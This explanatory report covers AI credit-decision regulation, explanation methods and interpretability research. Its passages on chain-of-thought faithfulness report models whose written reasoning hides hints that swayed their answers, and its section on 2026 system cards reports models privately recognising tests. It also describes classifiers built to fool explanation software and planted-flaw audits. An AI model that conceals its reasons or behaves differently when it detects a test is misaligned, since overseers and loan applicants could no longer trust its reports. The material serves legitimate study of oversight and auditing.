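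The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. The same bulletin rescinded the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. The agencies promised to ask the public about banks' use of generative AI but had not yet done so by 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). An opinion column in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepted that the old guidance did not suit language models but objected that the agencies had put nothing in its place.

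The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and covers uses that include credit decisions. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. Examiners should give more weight to what could happen if a system fails, and to how much it can do without a person, than to how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that drafts internal documents.

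NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the OCC's framework does not deal with models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The first complaint is somewhat unfair. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework lists explainability among the things a bank may assess before using a system, warns that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and notes that banks' legal duties are unchanged.

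Those duties already include giving reasons for refusing credit, so a guaranteed explanation would add little to Regulation B. Audits would add more, because applicants cannot tell whether the reason they receive is the true one. The framework sets no enforceable requirements, although Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks usually follow such guidance closely.

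*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies are the main supervisors of about 79 per cent of American banks, and that their umbrella group published its own questions for examiners in September. Colorado will go further than federal law by requiring banks there, from 1 January 2027, to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A customer could then spot a stranger's unpaid debt in their file without knowing how the model weighed it. But if a language model has read 200 pages of bank statements and letters, most people may not check them all.

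### The European right to an explanation

European law requires more than a list of factors. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. The ruling rests on the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

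The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. It suggested that the agency could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking the explanation. An American letter that lists only "length of residence" would probably fall short, since it leaves out how that factor affected the decision.

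This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means. A lender might try to avoid the obligation by having an employee approve each refusal, but the same Court ruled in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which people play a larger part. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies, unless other EU law already provides it, to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessments of individuals' creditworthiness. A bank would therefore have to explain a decision even if it had bought the model from a developer that told it very little.

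The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. Its draft delayed the start of Chapter III, which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, but did not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter. If the postponement takes that form, it could be disputed whether a refused borrower can use the Article 86 right before the classification rules apply, so a lender should check the amended text before relying on either date.

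### Shapley values and counterfactuals

When a model is too complex to interpret directly, a lender can use a separate method after a decision to work out which factors mattered. *3 Ways to Limit Risks of Black Box AI in Financial Services*, a 2024 Law360 article by lawyers, suggests using one such method, Shapley values, to find the reasons to put in refusal letters.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a short credit history, and anyone with both late payments and high card use. An applicant has all three problems. We can divide the blame for the refusal among them using a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. We start with an applicant who has none of the problems and whom the lender would accept. We then add the three problems one at a time, in every possible order, and record which one turns the acceptance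 into a refusal.

| First | Second | Third | Problem that causes the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | Late payments | High card use | Short history |
| Short history | High card use | Late payments | Short history |
| Late payments | Short history | High card use | Short history |
| High card use | Short history | Late payments | Short history |
| Late payments | High card use | Short history | High card use |
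| High card use | Late payments | Short history | Late payments |

Short history causes the refusal in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Late payments and high card use each get 1/6. A lender that had to pick one principal reason would pick short history, and the applicant might reasonably wait a few years and apply again. But the lender would refuse them again, because late payments and high card use together are enough for a refusal.

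A counterfactual explanation would have warned them. It gives a change to the application that would have reversed the decision, which is the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested. No single change would have been enough for this applicant, who needed a longer history and either a clean payment record or lower card use. Counterfactuals have a different weakness, since there are often several and the lender chooses which to give. The lender could truthfully say, "We would have accepted you with a longer history and no late payments," and the applicant may never learn that reducing their card use would have worked as well as clearing up the late payments.

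"The principal reason" is ambiguous here because two ways of testing for it give different answers. The first test adds one problem at a time to a clean application. Only a short history leads to a refusal, so by this test it is the principal reason. The second test removes one problem at a time from this application. Removing any one of the three does not change the decision, so by this test no single factor is the principal reason. A more transparent model would not remove the ambiguity, since the rule is already one sentence long and anyone can read it.

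Regulation B answers part of the question. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender that refuses someone because of a factor that triggers automatic denial must name that factor, so the letter has to mention short history. The commentary is unclear about how to handle a second set of grounds that would have been enough without the first. The safest course is to name all three problems, which stays within the suggested maximum of four. The applicant still would not know from that letter which combination to fix, but nothing in Regulation B prevents the lender from adding a sentence that explains it.

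Shapley values also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. If the comparison applicant instead has late payments but neither of the other problems, short history and high card use get 1/2 each, and late payments get nothing because both applicants have them. The points table above shows the same effect. When a model adds up points, a factor's Shapley value is the difference between the applicant's points for that factor and the comparison group's average, which is the gap that both of the commentary's methods use. Lenders have therefore, in effect, already been using Shapley values for simple scores. But when factors interact, as late payments and card use do in the lender's rule, fixing a factor with a large Shapley value may achieve nothing.

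A real model may use thirty factors, which can form more than a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Mixing one applicant's details with another's can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year credit history, and the model's outputs for them may mean little. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but stopped when they detected the artificial cases that explanation software generates. The software's explanations then often left race out. A lender is unlikely to build such a classifier by accident, but an auditor who has only the explanations could miss one built on purpose.

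In a footnote to its withdrawn circular, the CFPB cautioned that such methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) likewise recommends testing a method in the setting where the lender will use it. One check is to take a sample of refusals, change the factors named in each, both one at a time and in combination, and run the model again. This takes little computation when the model's input is a table of numbers. The lender still can't promise a loan to an applicant who changes those factors, since the model may have changed by the time they reapply, and changing one thing in real life can change another. For instance, closing a credit card may raise the share of the remaining limit that the borrower is using.

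### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model that reads a whole loan file has no fixed list of factors to add and remove. A lender could delete a sentence from the file and run the model again, but a long file contains many sentences, and their meanings depend on one another. Asking the model why it refused the loan is far easier. The model will nearly always answer, usually fluently, and people who read such answers tend to believe the model more, whether or not it is right.

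When a model is asked to explain a decision, it generates the explanation by predicting the next token, just as it generated the decision, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes what determined the decision. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) demonstrates this. The researchers gave models several worked examples before a multiple-choice question and arranged the options so that the correct answer to every example was (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the real question, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting these biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

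Newer models write long reasoning before they answer, which might give a more accurate record. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. They counted how often the written reasoning in these cases mentioned using the hint, and corrected for answers that changed by chance.

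When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is a poor sign of faithfulness. Further training that rewarded correct answers made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first, but the rate at which it mentioned hints levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on the harder one.

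The researchers counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, so these figures do not mean that three quarters of the model's reasoning is false. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. Models were asked whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some answered yes to both and justified each answer. This happened on 13 per cent of question pairs with GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. The same Claude model therefore looks excellent on this test despite its poor result on the hint test. A lender should care more about the hint test, because it detects influences that the reasoning leaves out, and these are harder to notice than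 contradictions.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models acknowledged using the hints between about 40 and 90 per cent of the time, so some did so much more often than the two models Anthropic tested. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87 per cent of the models' reasoning traces but only about 29 per cent of their final answers, so anyone who sees just the answer or a summary of the reasoning may not learn that a hint was used.

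The exact percentages depend on how the reasoning is judged. In a companion paper, Young applied three methods to the same reasoning and got overall rates of roughly 70, 74 and 83 per cent, and the ranking of the models changed with the method. Neither paper covers the commercial models that most banks would buy in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports a more encouraging result. METR objected that most planted hints are so easy to use that a model doesn't need to write about them. When METR made the hints hard enough to require several steps of work, the written reasoning almost always showed the models using them. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about work that a model can do only by writing it down.

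Loan decisions involve both kinds of influence. To compare an applicant's debts with their income across a dozen documents, a model will probably have to write down intermediate figures, which a clerk can check. An applicant's surname or neighbourhood can affect the answer without any written steps, and lenders most need to rule out this kind of influence. If the neighbourhood changes the decision but the written reasoning discusses only income and debts, a refusal letter copied from that reasoning would break Regulation B by leaving out a principal reason. Neither the applicant nor the loan officer would see anything wrong with the letter.

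Staff can test a model's stated reason by changing the relevant facts in the file. If the stated reason is missed payments, they can remove the payments from the file and run the model several times, since its answers may vary. But for the applicant with three problems, the decision may stay the same even if the missed payments were a genuine reason, because another problem is sufficient on its own. Staff should therefore also add the missed payments to a file that the model accepts. Both tests cover only the reasons that staff think to try. Examining the model's internal computations might reveal others, but few lenders could do that themselves.

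A lender can avoid most of this by using the language model only to extract figures and leaving the decision to a readable formula, which supplies the reasons. The model can still misread a payslip. The refusal letter would then accurately give "income" as the reason, even though the income figure was wrong. The applicant could discover the mistake only by seeing the figure, which Colorado will require banks to show.

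## What can be learned by looking inside a model

A lender can test whether a model uses applicants' neighbourhoods by changing them in the files and running the model again, but someone has to suspect this influence first. Interpretability researchers hope to find such influences by examining the model's internal computations. They can record every number in the network and change any of them, which gives them an advantage over people who study brains, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

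### Activations, neurons and superposition

A model uses the same weights for every question, and from them it computes a new set of numbers, called activations, for each input. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through dozens of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and other layers contain neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in a token's list by its own weights, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a simple function to get its activation. It then adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by that activation, to the list, which later layers use.

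Some neurons seem to stand for a single concept, but many don't, which makes interpretability much harder. Early researchers found a neuron in an image model that detected cars, based partly on whether wheel-detecting neurons were active lower in the picture. Another neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, Amodei recalls, they found that the vast majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

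The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. For example, two neurons can store three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The directions could be A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that concept's direction, adds the results, and ignores anything negative. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so only A registers. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings for A and B are both 0.5, which is weaker but still correct.

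The scheme works well if the concepts seldom occur together. Someone who watched only the first neuron would see its activation change with all three concepts and might conclude that it meant nothing. Longer lists can hold far more directions that barely interfere with one another, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The cheapest way to look for a concept is a probe, a simple formula that reads it from the activations. A researcher collects labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and records the model's activations for each. Software then looks for a direction w and an offset b that bring this quantity close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the others:

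p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, and w·a means multiplying each activation by the matching number in w and adding the results. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes a anyway. A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for and collected examples of. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not be using it.

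A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the aim as a sparse, linear reconstruction. In the standard version, the software adjusts the dictionary to make this quantity small, averaged over many activations:

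‖a − (b + Σ fᵢdᵢ)‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder calculates fᵢ from a and sets it to zero if the result is negative. The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term.

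Suppose two neurons both reach an activation of 2 whenever a text mentions a court. The autoencoder could use one direction for each neuron, with a total strength of 4, or a single diagonal direction with a strength of 2.83. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the second, so the dictionary gains a "court" feature.

The penalty also distorts the result. If only one feature is present, with a true strength of s, the autoencoder is trained to minimise (s − f)² + λf, where f is its estimate of that strength. The minimum is at f = s − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore understates the feature's strength and misses features weaker than λ/2, although a weak feature may matter. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed a modified design to reduce these side effects.

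A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. If Amodei's guess of a billion concepts is right, these features cover at most about 3 per cent of them.

Labels like these can be wrong even when they seem plausible. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found what looked like brain activity tracking the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks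 whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be false. A researcher who reports a feature should therefore run the same tool on an untrained network and show that the real model gives a clearly different result.

Another check is to change the strength of a feature and see how the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes about. The method works only within limits. When Anthropic turned 29 features up and down by factors from −20 to 20, the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell markedly outside the range from −5 to 5. Beyond that range, a change in behaviour may show only that the researchers have damaged the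 model.

### Tracing an answer from input to output

Features are more informative when researchers can see how one leads to another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

Researchers first trained a replacement for the layers that contain neurons, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the neurons. For each prompt, they ran the replacement alongside the real model and added correction terms wherever the two differed, so that the final output matched. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. The resulting graph was usually far too large to read, so they removed the parts that contributed little and grouped the remaining features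 by hand. Finally, they tested the simplified graph by changing features in the real model.

The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain that result, although the researchers found that the model also used such a shortcut.

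A failed test of this kind is harder to interpret. If a shortcut alone can produce "Austin", suppressing the Texas features might leave the answer unchanged even though the model was using them. The refused borrower with three problems posed the same difficulty, because fixing only one of them would not have changed the decision. A successful test can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because Lindsey and colleagues' procedure guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

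### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Traces of simple arithmetic show that a model's method can be far from the one people learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and found two main calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

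When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That method is correct, but the trace showed no such steps. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation that contained this question and found the same features active, so the model had not switched methods. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process.

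The last-digit feature was also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. One was a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so each volume's year is 1959 plus the volume number, and the feature helped the model predict 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who saw only the citation would probably have guessed that the model had memorised the date.

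Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm. On a ten-hour clock face, for example, moving nine hours on from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. The two accounts may describe different methods, or the same method studied with different tools. Until someone applies both sets of tools to one model, a finding about addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku should not be assumed to hold for another product.

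### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these show only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also contain correction terms that have no interpretation. The method takes the attention layers' behaviour as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. If the decisive step in a loan refusal happened there, the graph would show its effects but not the reason for it.

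The team's medical example suggests what a good trace could offer a hospital. The researchers described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in her upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and a mild headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model's answer was visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never named that condition, but features for it were active, and their strongest inputs were the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

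A doctor could use that information, because it identifies the diagnosis behind the question and the facts that led to it. But the team chose a textbook case, and a doctor would most want help with unclear ones. The team also cautioned against treating the case as a reason to trust a model's medical answers without an expert. In another of their cases, a man had swollen ankles and breathlessness, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The trace did not make clear what had activated the features for one of the heart conditions involved.

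### What the methods have done in practice

By April 2025, Anthropic had tested its interpretability tools in an experiment where one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to find the flaw. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some of them used the tools productively.

His account omits how many teams failed and what access each team had, which largely determine what the exercise proves. A team with the training data can search it for suspicious documents without examining the network. In this exercise, searching by meaning was a good alternative to sparse autoencoders. The teams also knew there was a flaw to find, whereas an auditor of a real product doesn't know whether there is one and so has to decide when to stop looking.

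In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on their attempts to use sparse autoencoders for a more ordinary job, detecting harmful requests to a model with 9 billion weights. Some of the requests used jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's safety training. Others contained harmful text but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in it. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on new requests, including kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training examples.

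An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector based on one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Even a probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the real activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

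The autoencoder did help in one way, by showing that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant details such as closing brackets. The team corrected this before comparing the methods. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also expose such faults in data and match autoencoders on other detection tasks. Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling failures.

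The probe's success matters to adopters because a company that runs an open model and has a few thousand examples of the requests it wants to stop could build a monitor at little cost. The monitor would not show why a request was harmful, and its accuracy on one set of jailbreaks does not guarantee that it would detect new ones.

Examining a model's internals can also correct a false impression from outside tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that other developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they examined appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, so evaluators who only questioned the models would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

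### Internal methods in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic now examines models' internals as part of its checks before release. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it studied misbehaviour using sparse autoencoder features, directions that represent emotions, and a tool that translates activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes this tool. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction close to the original.

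The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, since even a short conversation can activate thousands of features. In the audit of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. Anthropic was wise to check such findings by other means, because the training rewards a description for allowing the second model to rebuild the activation, and a description could do that while containing false details.

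Claude Mythos 5.2's system card reports how often models recognised a test without saying so. An automated investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

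In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a hospital reading the 43 per cent figure would want to know whether the model behaves worse when it detects no test, and by how much. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing the relevant features and repeating the tests, although suppressing them too strongly could degrade the model. The figure also depends on an automated judge's reading of internal data whose meaning is uncertain. Still, nobody could have produced it from the model's answers alone.

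### What a bank could do with them

Tatsat and Shater (2026), two researchers at Barclays, brought interpretability to the attention of financial risk managers in *Beyond the black box*, a technical paper that Risk.net published in September. They present the study of a model's internal mechanisms as a way to identify and locate changes in them. Banks could use this when a supplier's update changes a model's assessments of borrowers and they want to know what else has changed.

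Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of specially trained open models with the same neurons in the original versions, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden. A bank could try the same with an open model that it or a contractor has adapted, as long as it keeps a copy of the original.

All of these methods require the model's activations or weights. A bank that uses a closed model through a programming interface usually receives only text, so the bank has to rely on the developer to examine the model and report the findings.

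Access to the weights would not be enough to write refusal letters either. Lenders need reasons for every refusal, and a method that gives satisfying insight for only a quarter of prompts cannot supply them. Tracing also explains only one token at a time. If the token "refuse" comes after several pages of written reasoning, the trace might show mainly that it followed from a conclusion already in the text.

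### Are single neurons readable after all?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published that October by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". It estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

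He argues that neurons which seem to mix unrelated things often started with one idea and gradually extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its uses look arbitrary to someone who sees only the finished neuron. He also retrained an old image model with ordinary improvements to its design, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent. If he is right, researchers can study the network itself and may not need an autoencoder that discards part of it.

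Other evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers could describe a model's computations with as few neurons as autoencoder features. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at what activates neurons, but in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still be active in unrelated contexts at different times. One neuron they describe promotes the name John both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has a single effect on the output, but a reader would still need the context to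 know why it was active.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion paper, has the most detailed measurements. The team studied an open model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The team then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

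That test is easier than it sounds. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a hundred, and the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time on both active and inactive passages. In 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. The team also replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This is a good result, but the description still leaves out part of the neuron's effect.

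The 2.9 per cent figure is also an average, so it could include rare but severe errors. The prediction error is the quantity L that developers minimise in training. If L is normally 2, a rise of 2.9 per cent adds an average of 0.058 per token. The error could rise slightly on every token, or it could rise by 5.8 on one token in a hundred, which would divide the probability of the right word by about 330. The difference might not matter to a researcher studying grammar, but it would matter to a hospital if that word was a dose.

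inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models and allowed the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed for each token still rose. In the Gemma 3 family it went from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 33 days without sleep to read the descriptions behind one token. Software could read them faster, but it would still have to work out how they combine. The same post notes that the model Goodfire tested also has an expert that is always on, which Goodfire left untouched. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8.

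These results do not refute Cammarata, whose claim was about whether each neuron has one main job. The post's author plans to test the 90 per cent figure but had not done so by the end of November. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the number depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading developers knows whether the methods work on those developers' unpublished designs, but expects that at least some of the methods do.

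More than one group has now found good evidence that most neurons have a describable role, which was not the case in 2023. This makes the parts of a network easier to study, but an adopter needs to know what the parts do together. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

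### The goal for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which could mean by the start of that year or some time during it. The word "most" is a bigger difficulty, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems and so nobody can say what share of them a method finds.

Planted flaws offer a partial solution. Researchers could give 100 models different flaws, mix in some sound models, and count both the flaws the auditors find and their false alarms. Even if the auditors did well, flaws that arise by accident might be harder to find than planted ones. The exercise Amodei described had one planted problem, which is enough to show that the tools can help but not to estimate how often they do.

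On the published evidence, the field has not reached the goal of reliably detecting most problems as of December 2026. A probe can reliably detect a problem that researchers have defined and collected examples of, at least in the conditions they tested. Other tools have uncovered hidden behaviours in specially trained models and shown that commercial models can recognise tests without saying so. The largest gap is in detecting problems that nobody has thought to look for. Progress has been quick, though. Anthropic first extracted millions of features from a commercial model in May 2024, and within two years its checks before release included methods that examine a model's internals.

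### Can looking inside show that a problem is absent?

Even if Anthropic met its goal, an adopter could not conclude that a model with no detected problems had none. Suppose one model in ten has a certain kind of flaw, and a scan finds 80 per cent of these flaws without false alarms. Of 100 models, 10 have the flaw and the scan misses 2 of them. It also passes the 90 sound models, so a model that passes has a 2 in 92 chance of being flawed, or about 2.2 per cent. If the scan finds only 30 per cent of flaws, the chance is 7 in 97, or about 7.2 per cent, which is not much better than the 10 per cent chance without a scan. An adopter that doesn't know the detection rate can't tell how much a pass lowers the risk.

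Explaining one output does not put a limit on a model's errors. A trace of the Dallas answer explains why the model answered "Austin" to that prompt, but it is little help in predicting how the model will answer a question about tax. To set a limit, someone would have to show that the model cannot go wrong in a specified way on any input it might receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 20 tokens. Testing them all is impossible, so the proof would have to come from understanding the model's mechanism.

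*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports the full verification of a network trained only to add whole numbers. The researchers then inserted it into a larger untrained network and trained the combination to subtract as well. The new network made extensive use of the verified parts, which made it easier to verify. Unlike full verification, the trace of 36 + 59 in Claude does not guarantee that the model will get other sums right, because it only explains how the model got that one right.

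Addition suits this kind of proof because every sum has one right answer. Nobody has defined a good summary of a patient's notes as precisely, so nobody can prove that a model writes good ones. No current method provides this kind of proof for a large language model in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown "severe pervasive misalignment" in its models, meaning a serious tendency to pursue aims the developer did not intend across a wide range of situations, is "very unlikely". The company bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause such problems, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Having several grounds strengthens the case, but they can fail together. If models often recognise tests without revealing it, the reassuring results from both earlier and current models become less convincing.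 The report lists among its limitations the possibility that such recognition is more common than Anthropic believes.

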